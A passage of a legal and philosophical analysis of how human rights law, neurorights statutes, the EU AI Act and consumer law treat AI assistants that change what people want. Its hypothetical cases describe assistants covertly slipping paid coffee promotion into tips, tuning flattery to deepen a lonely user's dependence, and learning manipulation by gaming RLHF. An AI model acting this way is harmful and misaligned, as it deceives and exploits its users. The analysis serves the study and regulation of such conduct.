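A comparison of "equal effects" also has to include whether the person had a chance to weigh the influence. If it counted only the final change in what someone thinks, showing Ben his figures would be no better than using an electrode to make him give up the restaurant. Ratoff's question about reasons therefore applies here too.

Cassinadri drops the requirement that an influence be direct but keeps the requirement of harm. On this account, an influence violates mental integrity if it lacks consent, bypasses reasoning and causes mental harm. Wearing a perfume that stirs slight feelings in other people is fine. A chemist whose perfume made everyone fall in love with him would violate their cognitive liberty, but he would violate their mental integrity only if he also harmed them. Tom could complain at most about his cognitive liberty, and only if the change is significant enough.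 Ruth could complain about her mental integrity if the compliments bypassed her reasoning and left her worse off. The drawback is that harm determines whether a wrong counts as a violation of mental integrity or only of cognitive liberty, and harm is often the hardest thing to establish about someone who is content.

### A device that someone thinks with

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has dementia and writes down anything he needs to remember. To get to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. This view is known as the extended mind thesis. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) don't defend the thesis, but they work out what it would mean for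 the right to mental integrity. If this view is correct, tearing the page out of Otto's notebook could infringe his mental integrity just as rearranging Inga's memories would infringe hers. Tampering with someone's smartphone might also infringe their mental integrity. On one of the stricter tests, a device is part of the mind only if it and its user continuously influence each other during a task, and a phone could meet that condition.

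An assistant that Tom uses all day to remember, plan and decide could also pass. If so, the company would have altered part of Tom's mind when it secretly adjusted the assistant to favour coffee, and he would have a complaint even before the assistant mentioned coffee. This conclusion may be too broad, since many ordinary software updates would need his consent for the same reason.

Tom's assistant also differs from Otto's notebook, which contains what Otto wrote, because it brings in material that serves somebody else's aims. If the assistant is part of Tom's mind, one part of his mind has been manipulating the rest. Cassinadri deals with such cases by protecting the mind in layers, with stronger protection for the person's biological mind when the device manipulates it. This is sensible, but the extended mind thesis then adds little to Ruth's and Tom's complaints about what the assistant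 said to them. It adds more when someone alters or removes a device that a person relies on.

### Manipulation and exploitation

What happened to Tom would naturally be called manipulation, which philosophers often take to mean influence that bypasses people's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, though they disagree about the exact definition. Ligthart (2025), in *Enslaving Minds*, cites an account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum on which the influence must be hidden. Tom's case fits this account, but Ruth's fits only if the influence counts as hidden because she doesn't know how the compliments adapt to her. McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, complains that manipulation has no clear definition and suggests starting from the mental processes that make autonomy possible, such as control over one's own attention.

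On most definitions, manipulation can be justified. Aylsworth argues in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that manipulating people's desires through advertising is justifiable if they accept it or would accept it. Someone might ask an assistant to flatter them into going for a run. But their acceptance doesn't justify the influence if it is simply a product of that influence, as the contented Alice's was.

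This is a problem for lawyers who want freedom of thought to include a right against manipulation. Freedom of thought is absolute, and Ligthart argues that an absolute right can't forbid something that is sometimes justified, such as a government nudge towards vaccination. A ban on manipulation would also be too narrow, because someone can coerce people into changing their thoughts without manipulating them.

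Ligthart turns instead to exploitation, which underlies the absolute prohibition of slavery. Exploiting people roughly means using their weaknesses to gain control over them for one's own benefit. Some philosophers think this is wrong even when it does no harm, because having one's weaknesses used is degrading. Ligthart identifies the gravest cases using three conditions that the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic proposed for modern slavery: the exploiter must abuse a vulnerability, gain excessively from it, and continue the conduct over time.

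Ben's assistant abused no vulnerability. Ruth's loneliness is a vulnerability, and the flattery went on for months. It doesn't matter whether anyone hid the flattery. Whether the company's gain was excessive depends on what it earned and what she lost. Tom's campaign was also sustained, and Ligthart counts ordinary biases, which would include a liking for the familiar, among the weaknesses someone can abuse. But Tom has lost very little. Neither case comes close to the domination Ligthart has in mind, such as steering someone's choices so completely that one practically owns their decision-making. Ligthart offers this as an exploration and leaves open whether the comparison with slavery works.

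Exploitation also comes in degrees, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that merely unfair exploitation could be justified on balance. It must therefore meet conditions of severity before it can support an absolute ban. Similar conditions could be added to manipulation, and Keese and Leiser, whom Ligthart discusses, count only manipulation that undermines autonomy in a "sufficiently global" way. Exploitation is still the better basis for such a ban, because the law already treats its worst forms as an affront to human dignity that nothing can justify. The drawback of requiring excessive gain is that an assistant that gradually converted its users to a religion might not count as exploiting them if nobody profited.

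### Where to draw the line

Ratoff's boundary fits the three cases best, provided that it is combined with rules against lying and disguised advocacy. It permits what Ben's assistant does without relying on his consent, and it allows Tom to complain even though he is happy with his coffee. Ruth can object to any lies and to an attachment that the compliments don't support. The drawback is that a great deal of ordinary advertising and charm would count as slightly wrong. A threshold of significance like Ligthart's would keep most of that out of court, and probably Tom's complaint too, which seems acceptable for a taste in drinks. An absolute ban on exploitation could be added for the worst cases, but it would not help most people who use an assistant.

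Ratoff's account has another gap that matters for Ruth, because it covers only intentional actions and perhaps nobody intended the flattery. The assistant's training may have favoured whatever kept people talking. Ligthart warns against making intention a condition of the right, because people would then have no protection against serious side effects, such as depression caused by compulsory medication in forensic psychiatry. Without that condition, however, an assistant's developers could infringe the right through an effect they could not have foreseen. It would be reasonable to excuse them for that, but not if they found out about the flattery and let it continue.

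## What do human rights and neurorights laws protect?

Ruth and Tom would want to complain about a company, but most laws that protect the mind are human rights laws, which mainly bind states. These laws can still help them. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report to the United Nations General Assembly, recalls that states have duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Protecting a right includes stopping private parties, such as companies, from violating it.

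In a Dutch case, a man sexually assaulted a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability in a privately run home. She couldn't file the necessary criminal complaint herself, and Dutch law didn't allow her father to file it for her. In 1985 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Netherlands had violated her right to respect for her private life, although no official had harmed her. Ruth could similarly argue that her government had failed to protect her from the company behind her assistant. But she would be suing the government, not the company, and courts usually leave governments wide choice in how to protect people.

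Duties can also apply to companies more directly. Some countries let people bring constitutional claims against private firms, and legislatures can impose duties on firms by statute. Companies should also respect human rights under the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles, but these aren't binding.

### The EU Charter and the European Convention

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". It binds the EU's own institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Most of the article is about medicine and biology (it bans human reproductive cloning, for example), but the right isn't confined to those fields. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) cites the view of an EU network of legal experts that Article 3 covers brainwashing as well as psychiatric treatment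 without consent. On that view, a text-based assistant could in principle interfere with the right. It is less certain whether manipulation counts as interference. Some scholars think it does, but Shaheed reported in 2021 that the courts had not yet elaborated on the point.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including non-EU states such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. Article 8 protects private life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that this includes mental integrity. The Court has applied this protection to threats, defamation and bullying at school, so influence through text isn't excluded.

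However, the people in these cases suffered, and Ligthart and colleagues find it less clear how far the right covers interference that doesn't threaten anyone's mental health. Ruth would have a reasonable argument if the flattery had isolated her and made her ill, but Tom, who is enjoying his coffee, would have a much weaker one. Article 8 also protects personal data, so it is one of the main European safeguards against mind-reading, but it is a qualified right.

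Article 9 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and the European Court has issued two judgments under it about changing minds through conversation. In 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, visited a woman at her home in Crete and talked to her about religion. Her husband, a cantor at the local Orthodox church, told the police, and the Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism. In 1993 the Court held that Greece had violated his freedom of religion, because its courts hadn't shown that he had used improper means. The judgment gives violence, brainwashing and "improper pressure on people in distress or in need" as examples of such means.

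Five years later, the Court considered three Greek air force officers who had tried to convert other people. It accepted their convictions for approaching airmen under their command, who might have found it hard to walk away from a superior. It did not accept their convictions for approaching civilians, over whom they had no such authority.

This is probably the closest that European human rights law has come to Ruth's situation. Someone could argue that her loneliness put her in need and that the flattery was improper pressure. But nobody outranks her, and she can close the app. More importantly, both judgments were about what a state may punish. They don't require a state to punish it, so they give Ruth little help if her government does nothing.

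### Freedom of thought in the International Covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds more than 170 states. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, and Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, treats both as absolute. Shaheed quotes a commentator who calls thought a process and opinion its result. Ligthart and colleagues think the exact boundary between the two hardly matters, since both have the same protection.

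Shaheed, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote the first comprehensive account of freedom of thought within the UN system. The account, which isn't binding, proposes four possible elements of the right: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should create conditions in which people can think freely. Shaheed adds that it is uncertain what the last element would require, and some people he consulted feared that governments would use it to justify propaganda.

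Scholars have proposed three kinds of impermissible alteration. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes the brain's chemistry or function directly, without free and informed consent. Manipulation works through a person's psychological processes and controls them. An assistant that only talks can't modify anyone in this sense and would rarely threaten them, so a complaint against it would usually have to allege manipulation.

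To identify manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the intended influence, whether the influencer had much more power, and whether the influence did harm. The list isn't exhaustive, and some commentators think harm makes a violation worse but isn't required. Tom's case suggests manipulation on the first three questions. He never agreed to the coffee campaign, no reasonable person would have taken the holiday tips for advertising, and the company controlled what he saw. Although the campaign only promoted coffee, it may therefore have violated an absolute human right.

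The drafters of the Covenant agreed that ordinary persuasion should fall outside the right, and the legal scholar Malcolm Evans has warned that a broad reading could prohibit advertising altogether. Because the right is absolute, a court can't accept even a minor interference as justified. It has to exclude such cases by interpreting the right narrowly.

Ligthart and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of compulsory psychiatric treatment. In many countries, doctors may give patients antipsychotic drugs without their consent in order to change delusional beliefs. If "thought" covers every kind of thought and the right is absolute, all such treatment is unlawful, including treatment that restores a patient's ability to think. Bublitz has proposed a narrow exception for people who can't decide for themselves. The treatment would have to aim at improving their thinking, be in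 their best interests, and not try to give them particular moral or political views.

Another answer is to apply the absolute right only to interferences that are serious enough. The law already protects the body this way, with an absolute ban on torture and a qualified right against lesser interferences. For the mind, Ligthart and colleagues suggest criteria much like Douglas's for a significant interference, and add how avoidable the interference was. They contrast political preferences with thoughts about which socks to wear. Tom's taste for coffee is closer to the choice of socks. If the assistant had spent those eight months working a party's slogans into his recipes, he would have a much better claim under the absolute right. Shaheed reports that Spain's Constitutional Court found that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor what each voter sees, threatens the constitutional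 principle of "ideological freedom".

The right to freedom of thought seems the better general solution, but it has very little case law behind it. Shaheed found only one case in which the Human Rights Committee may have considered an alleged violation of that right, concerning a South Korean prisoner whom the authorities had pressed to renounce his political beliefs. The Committee usually decides such cases under other rights. In 2021 another UN body, the Committee on the Rights of the Child, came closer to addressing AI assistants when it urged states to identify, define and prohibit digital practices, including automated systems, that manipulate children's thinking or interfere with their freedom of thought. That guidance covers text but wouldn't protect adults.

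Article 19 protects the freedom to express and receive ideas, so it also limits what a state can do to protect people. Ligthart and colleagues point out that people need other people's ideas to think freely. A government that tried to protect Ruth by dictating what assistants may discuss could easily leave her less free to think.

### Chile and the Emotiv ruling

Chile's constitutional amendment, which became law in October 2021, requires scientific and technological development to respect people's lives and their physical and psychological integrity. It also requires the legislature to give particular protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

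In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied these words to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought a headset and complained that the company was storing his brain data without adequate protection. Emotiv kept some users' anonymized data for research. The Court held that this use required specific consent, ordered the company to delete Girardi's data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Chilean law allows people to bring constitutional claims of this kind against private parties, so Girardi didn't have to show that the state had failed him.

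The case was about collecting and keeping information. Nobody alleged that the headset had changed what Girardi wanted, so the judgment gives little guidance on technology that changes what people want. The amendment's wording on brain activity wouldn't cover Ruth's messages either. She would do better to rely on a much older part of the same article, which protects "physical and psychological integrity" and doesn't mention the brain. A Chilean court might accept that argument, but the Emotiv ruling doesn't show that it would.

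### Neural data in Colorado and California

Colorado and California changed their privacy laws in 2024 to protect neural data, meaning data from measurements of the nervous system. Colorado treats neural data as sensitive data, which companies generally need consent to process, and California lets consumers limit how companies use it.

Both definitions depend on where the data came from. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) notes that California's definition expressly excludes information that a company infers from non-neural sources. Colorado treats neural data as part of a wider category, which covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. Colorado's new rule might therefore not apply to a company that recorded brain signals only to guess its customers' moods. Neither state's change restricts persuasion as such, so neither applies if Tom's assistant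 repeatedly recommends coffee without ever measuring his nervous system.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. According to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the main federal power belongs to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act case by case against unfair or deceptive business practices.

### One score from two sources

Horiuchi tests laws like these with two cases in which an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one case, software produced the score from brain signals that a wearable device recorded. In the other, it used the applicant's writing and old online posts. Everything else is the same, including the accuracy range, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the score.

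In California and Colorado, the brain recording may qualify for the special protection, while the writing doesn't. Chile's constitution singles out the brain recording too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to treating the two alike, because both scores may count as personal data and as profiling. It gives extra protection to a score that reveals something about health, whatever the source, and it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. (The EU's AI Act may again separate the two cases, since the European Commission's guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from its ban on inferring emotions at work.)

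The applicant would presumably care much more about losing the job than about where the score came from. The score might also be wrong. Horiuchi cites a study in which language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation. An employer would be foolish to reject anyone on that basis, but people can still lose a job over an inaccurate score. An accurate score could expose a weakness for somebody to exploit.

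There are sensible reasons to treat brain data separately. Collecting it can be invasive and hard to avoid, and a device may use it to stimulate the brain in real time. A rule based on where the data comes from is also easy to apply. A law that covered all "mental data" would be hard to limit, and it might encourage people to treat a program's guesses as facts about someone's mind.

Horiuchi proposes using the same test to decide whether the law covers either kind of score, and adding duties according to the risk. The rules would apply when technology produces a representation of a person, somebody treats it as evidence about that person's mind, and it can be linked to them. An employer who used either score would have to validate it for hiring, provide a human reviewer with the authority to disregard it, and give the applicant a way to challenge it. An implant would bring further duties,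 such as provision for its removal. Nobody has tested the proposal in practice, and Horiuchi accepts that its thresholds are provisional.

Horiuchi's proposal would presumptively prohibit the assistant from secretly recording that Ruth was lonely and using this to choose compliments that would impair her judgment, because that combines secrecy, a sensitive inference and manipulation designed to exploit it. But the proposal doesn't cover ordinary personalization based on what people do or choose. If the assistant had only learned which replies made Ruth's chats longer, without representing anything about her mind, the proposal might not apply, even though she would be just as attached to the assistant.

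Tom's case is even harder for this approach, because the company didn't need to infer anything about him. It could have given every user the same remarks about coffee. Horiuchi considers direct regulation of harmful activities the most serious alternative, and agrees that it should come first wherever a legislature can define the harmful act. To protect Tom, a legislature would have to define the act and regulate it directly.

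### UNESCO's Recommendation and the European ethics statement

All 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025. The Recommendation isn't binding. UN News (2025) describes such recommendations as guidance that can form the basis of national policies.

It covers more than the neural-data statutes do. As Horiuchi explains, paragraph 17 calls for the same ethical principles to apply to neural data and to non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Paragraph 83 recommends flexible rules that become stricter as the risk rises. Paragraphs 85 and 86 ask states to consider treating all of this data as sensitive. They also address practices such as making people hand it over in return for a service, sharing it without a legal basis or explicit permission, and using it for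 targeted advertising without informed consent.

On the ordinary meaning of these words, a chat log that reveals someone's fears would qualify. But the examples usually given are narrower. A guide by UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom mentions eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance, which are all signals from the body. A government could apply the Recommendation to text without stretching its wording, or exclude text and claim to have followed the examples.

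The Recommendation appears to cover influence on people more narrowly than inferences about them. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law firm's summary, it asks states to prohibit using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and to restrict using it for nudging. Those provisions wouldn't cover an assistant that manipulated people without neural data.

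Other recent UN work also concentrates on brain data. *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* (Brian Nougrères, 2025), a report by the Special Rapporteur on privacy, includes among its principles that neurodata should be recognized as highly sensitive. The Secretary-General's report of October 2026, described in Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), covers neurotechnology in justice systems and the risk that data from a gaming headset could become evidence in court.

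The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addresses systems that combine AI with neurotechnology in its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. The group compares the potential of these systems to that of large language models that "shape the language, thoughts, emotions, and preferences of their users". It argues that governing them requires more than protecting data, because they can adapt to a person and influence that person through continuous feedback.

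The Group uses language models as the familiar example of a technology that changes what people want, and neurotechnology as the newer one. This differs from most of the neurorights debate, in which brain devices are the main worry. The statement is advisory, so it creates no rights, and it still treats neuro-AI as fundamentally different from conventional digital systems. But its reasons for going beyond data protection also apply to Ruth's assistant, which adapts to her and influences her without needing a brain signal.

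### Protection against reading and against changing

| Text | Whom it binds | Reading a mind | Changing a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 3 | EU institutions, and member states applying EU law | Mostly a matter for the Charter's articles on privacy and data | Yes, though the scope is unsettled |
| European Convention, Article 8 | 46 states | Yes | Yes, most clearly where mental health suffers |
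| European Convention, Article 9 | 46 states | Forced disclosure of beliefs | Indoctrination |
| International Covenant, Articles 18 and 19 | More than 170 states | Forced disclosure of thoughts | Coercion, and perhaps serious manipulation |
| Chile's constitution | The state, and private parties through the courts | Yes, especially brain data | Psychological integrity, with no clear ruling on conversation |
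| Colorado and California statutes | Companies | Neural data | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody | Neural and non-neural data | Mainly limits on using neural data to influence people |

The laws that protect people against having their minds changed are mostly older and more general. They don't depend on a particular technology, so they can cover an AI assistant, but they bind states and leave much to the courts. The newer laws are more precise, and some bind companies, but they focus on who may collect and use brain data.

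These texts therefore pose fairly little legal risk to a company that changes what people want through ordinary conversation. Ruth's best argument is that Article 8 requires her government to protect her mental integrity, and she would probably need to show that her mental health had suffered. Tom has no realistic claim under any of these texts. His complaint is that an advertiser deceived him, which is better suited to consumer law than to a human rights court.

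## What do laws on manipulative AI forbid?

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, puts duties directly on companies, so Ruth and Tom wouldn't have to argue that their governments had failed to protect them. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both apply to the companies that supply a system and to those that use it.

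Both provisions ban manipulation only under certain conditions. Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. This must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Every condition has to hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm.

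*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

### Technique, distortion and harm

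A subliminal technique influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or opinions. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls the test of influence on values and opinions highly subjective and says authorities may find it difficult to apply.

A purposefully manipulative technique aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation can "game" RLHF, the training on human ratings used for many assistants. The definition therefore covers unintended flattery, which falls outside Ratoff's account of the right to mental autonomy. A company has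 a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong wouldn't normally count as deceptive, as long as the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

The Commission takes the concept of "material distortion" largely from consumer law. It means a substantial effect on behaviour and can include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting the person's behaviour. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but they may consider the particular person instead when the manipulation is highly personalized.

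Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how it builds up, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises don't normally qualify, but a serious effect on someone's health does. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that automated profiling to target voters could affect them significantly without harming them significantly. If Tom's assistant had worked a party's slogans into his recipes, he would have had a better claim under freedom of thought, but perhaps not a better one under Article 5.

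Alice might have a stronger case. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider intends to support a healthy lifestyle, but that exploits users' weaknesses and leads them into unhealthy habits or dangerous exercise. The ban applies if some users could reasonably be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions. The assistant that soothed Alice out of her diet comes close to this example, and her being content with the change wouldn't reduce the harm to her health.

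Article 5(1)(b) can apply even when an AI system doesn't impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because it protects people whose ability may already be limited. Their vulnerability must come from their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. The Commission reads this as excluding loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

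### Where persuasion ends

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives people accurate and relevant information, and leaves them able to judge it. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even when AI personalizes it, but a system that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulative. Consent can matter too. For example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques doesn't manipulate someone who knowingly chooses it.

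By these standards, Ben's assistant persuaded him to give up his restaurant, and Tom's assistant manipulated him into liking coffee. Tom still has no case under Article 5, because a taste for coffee isn't a significant harm.

In a more surprising example from the Commission, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer its users away from smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The example doesn't require users to have agreed to the technique. The chatbot is much like the barista who slipped an antidepressant into a gloomy customer's coffee. Anyone who thinks she wronged him, even though she did him good, should also have doubts about the chatbot.

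Article 5 therefore protects mental integrity in roughly Ienca and Andorno's sense, as freedom from mental harm, but unlike them it doesn't require the interference to act directly on the brain. It doesn't protect people against covert influence that leaves them no worse off, though other laws may.

### Six months with Ruth's assistant

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant has never lied to her. Over six months, her conversations with it grow from twenty minutes an evening to two hours, and she comes to want them more than her sister's visits. No single evening harms her. Has the company that provides the assistant broken the law?

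The condition about technique is probably met, because the assistant adapts its compliments to whatever keeps Ruth talking and she doesn't know it. The company could call this incidental, but that wouldn't be very convincing if it had trained the assistant to keep people talking. The condition can be met even though the assistant told no lies, since one type of technique is enough.

The condition about decisions is much harder to meet. Ruth decided to open the app about 180 times, once each evening, and each time she knew what the assistant was and what else she could do with her time. Her best argument is that she didn't know how the assistant was affecting her, since the Commission counts that knowledge as part of an informed decision. However, the assistant's effect on any one evening was slight, and the Commission excludes minor influences.

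It is also unclear what Ruth would "otherwise" have decided. Six months ago, she would not have spent two hours with the assistant. She has since become fond of it and might spend them even if the compliments stopped tonight. Article 5 doesn't specify whether to use her earlier or current preferences for the comparison. The test works well for fraud, where the victim wants to keep her savings and someone tricks her into acting against that wish. Ruth is doing what she wants, so her complaint, if she has one, is about how she came to want it.

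An authority could treat the six months as a single course of conduct. The Commission gives this reading some support, since it counts cumulative effects towards harm and says the ban can cover addiction-like behaviour even if the harm would come later. This reading seems the more sensible one, though it is in some tension with the instruction to interpret the bans narrowly.

Ruth's case most clearly fails the harm condition. In the European Commission's examples, the ban could apply to a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't apply to one whose human-like design makes people more engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. If Ruth had stopped sleeping or become depressed, she would resemble the users of the first app. If she is well and content, a regulator would have to show that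 preferring the assistant to her sister is itself a significant harm. It would also have to show that the compliments caused the change, since her sister may simply have become harder to get along with.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't help Ruth much, because it excludes loneliness. If she were very old and her judgment were declining, she could rely on her age. She would still need to show significant harm, but not that the assistant had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A child in her position would have a far stronger case, because the Commission specifically describes a human-like system that encourages unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend with it.

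### A regulator and a fine

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. Preparations were slow, and by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Member states said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the banned practices published that May. Authorities and courts have since had only four months to test the Commission's readings.

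The same review considered AI companions and addictive design. The Commission thinks Article 5 may already cover the most harmful cases and plans to monitor the rest, which would presumably include Ruth's.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended Article 5 but left its two manipulation bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2026 as the date they begin to apply. Such material is much easier to define than manipulative influence. The new bans depend on what a system produces and what safeguards it has, so nobody has to show that it distorted a decision or caused significant harm.

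The amendment also determines who would handle Ruth's complaint. If the same company built her assistant and the underlying model, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, alone supervises the assistant, with a few exceptions. The office can demand information and inspect business premises in the EU. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online tool Ruth could use to report the company. A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

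The Act is far more practical than a charter right to mental integrity because it specifies what a company must not do, which office investigates, and how large the fine can be. But none of the fine would go to Ruth, who would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### Consumer law and Tom's coffee

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers or putting aggressive pressure on them. The European Commission notes that the directive doesn't require significant harm. A practice only needs to be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision.

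The Directive also treats hiding a commercial purpose as a misleading omission if doing so is likely to affect such a decision. Tom's assistant presented paid promotion as holiday tips, and he bought coffee. The Directive therefore gives him a claim that human rights law and Article 5 don't, even though he enjoys the coffee.

The Directive may also help Ruth. The Commission's 2021 guidance interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. Her decisions to keep using the assistant in the evenings might therefore qualify, and she wouldn't have to prove significant harm. She would still have to show that she wouldn't otherwise have made those decisions, which again raises the question of which version of Ruth to compare her with.

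The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Many assistants aren't legally online platforms, so the ban often wouldn't apply to them.

The planned Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law, could narrow the gap. The Commission's 2025 public consultation on it covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization. Consumer groups want stronger protection. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organization BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, tested the companion chatbots Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI and identified gaps in EU law. It attributes the risk to features such as memory, constant availability and the mirroring of users' emotions, which together create something like a relationship. A law could regulate these features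 directly, even if no user has made a bad decision.

### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York and California were among the first American states to pass laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though this is required only once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

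California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Unlike New York's law and Article 5, the California law lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

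Both laws are easier to apply than Article 5, because a court can check whether a notice appeared without investigating anyone's state of mind. Since August 2026, the EU has also required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. But Ruth always knew she was talking to an AI. In New York, she would see one notice each evening and stop talking an hour before the next one was due. She would not learn from any of these notices that the compliments were adapting to her.

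An earlier version of the California bill came closer to addressing her problem. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### Speech and adults' choices

One objection to such laws is that they restrict speech. An AI assistant produces words that people want to read, so a government that decides which conversations are too attractive is partly deciding what adults may hear. The US Supreme Court took a similar concern seriously in 2011, when it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California argued that games were different from other media because players take part in them, but the Court wasn't persuaded. Adults presumably have at least as strong a claim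 as minors to choose what they read and play.

*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* notes reported benefits of these systems for loneliness and mental health, alongside serious harms. Ruth may also have good reasons to prefer the assistant, for example if her sister doesn't listen to her. An official who told Ruth she had chosen the wrong companion would be making a decision that belongs to her.

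Defenders can reply that the laws regulate methods, not opinions. Under Article 5, a company may sell a warm, funny and flattering assistant that argues for almost anything. The appeal to Ruth's choice is also weaker if the assistant secretly shaped the preference behind that choice. And it isn't settled whether a chatbot's output has the same protection as a person's speech. In a lawsuit against the company behind Character AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to decide at that early stage that the output was protected speech.

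The reply works well for disclosure rules and bans on hidden techniques, but less well for a rule against making people too attached, because a regulator would have to decide how much affection for a machine is too much. The requirement of significant harm means regulators don't have to make that decision, which is a good reason to have it, even though it leaves Ruth without a remedy. A narrower rule could forbid companies from secretly tuning an assistant's compliments to keep people talking. Regulators could enforce it by examining how the company trained the assistant, without deciding whether Ruth ought to see more of her sister.

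## How far can AI systems change what people believe?

The laws on manipulation mostly depend on whether an AI system changes what people decide, or is likely to. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on beliefs and political opinions, most of which use the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. A control group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

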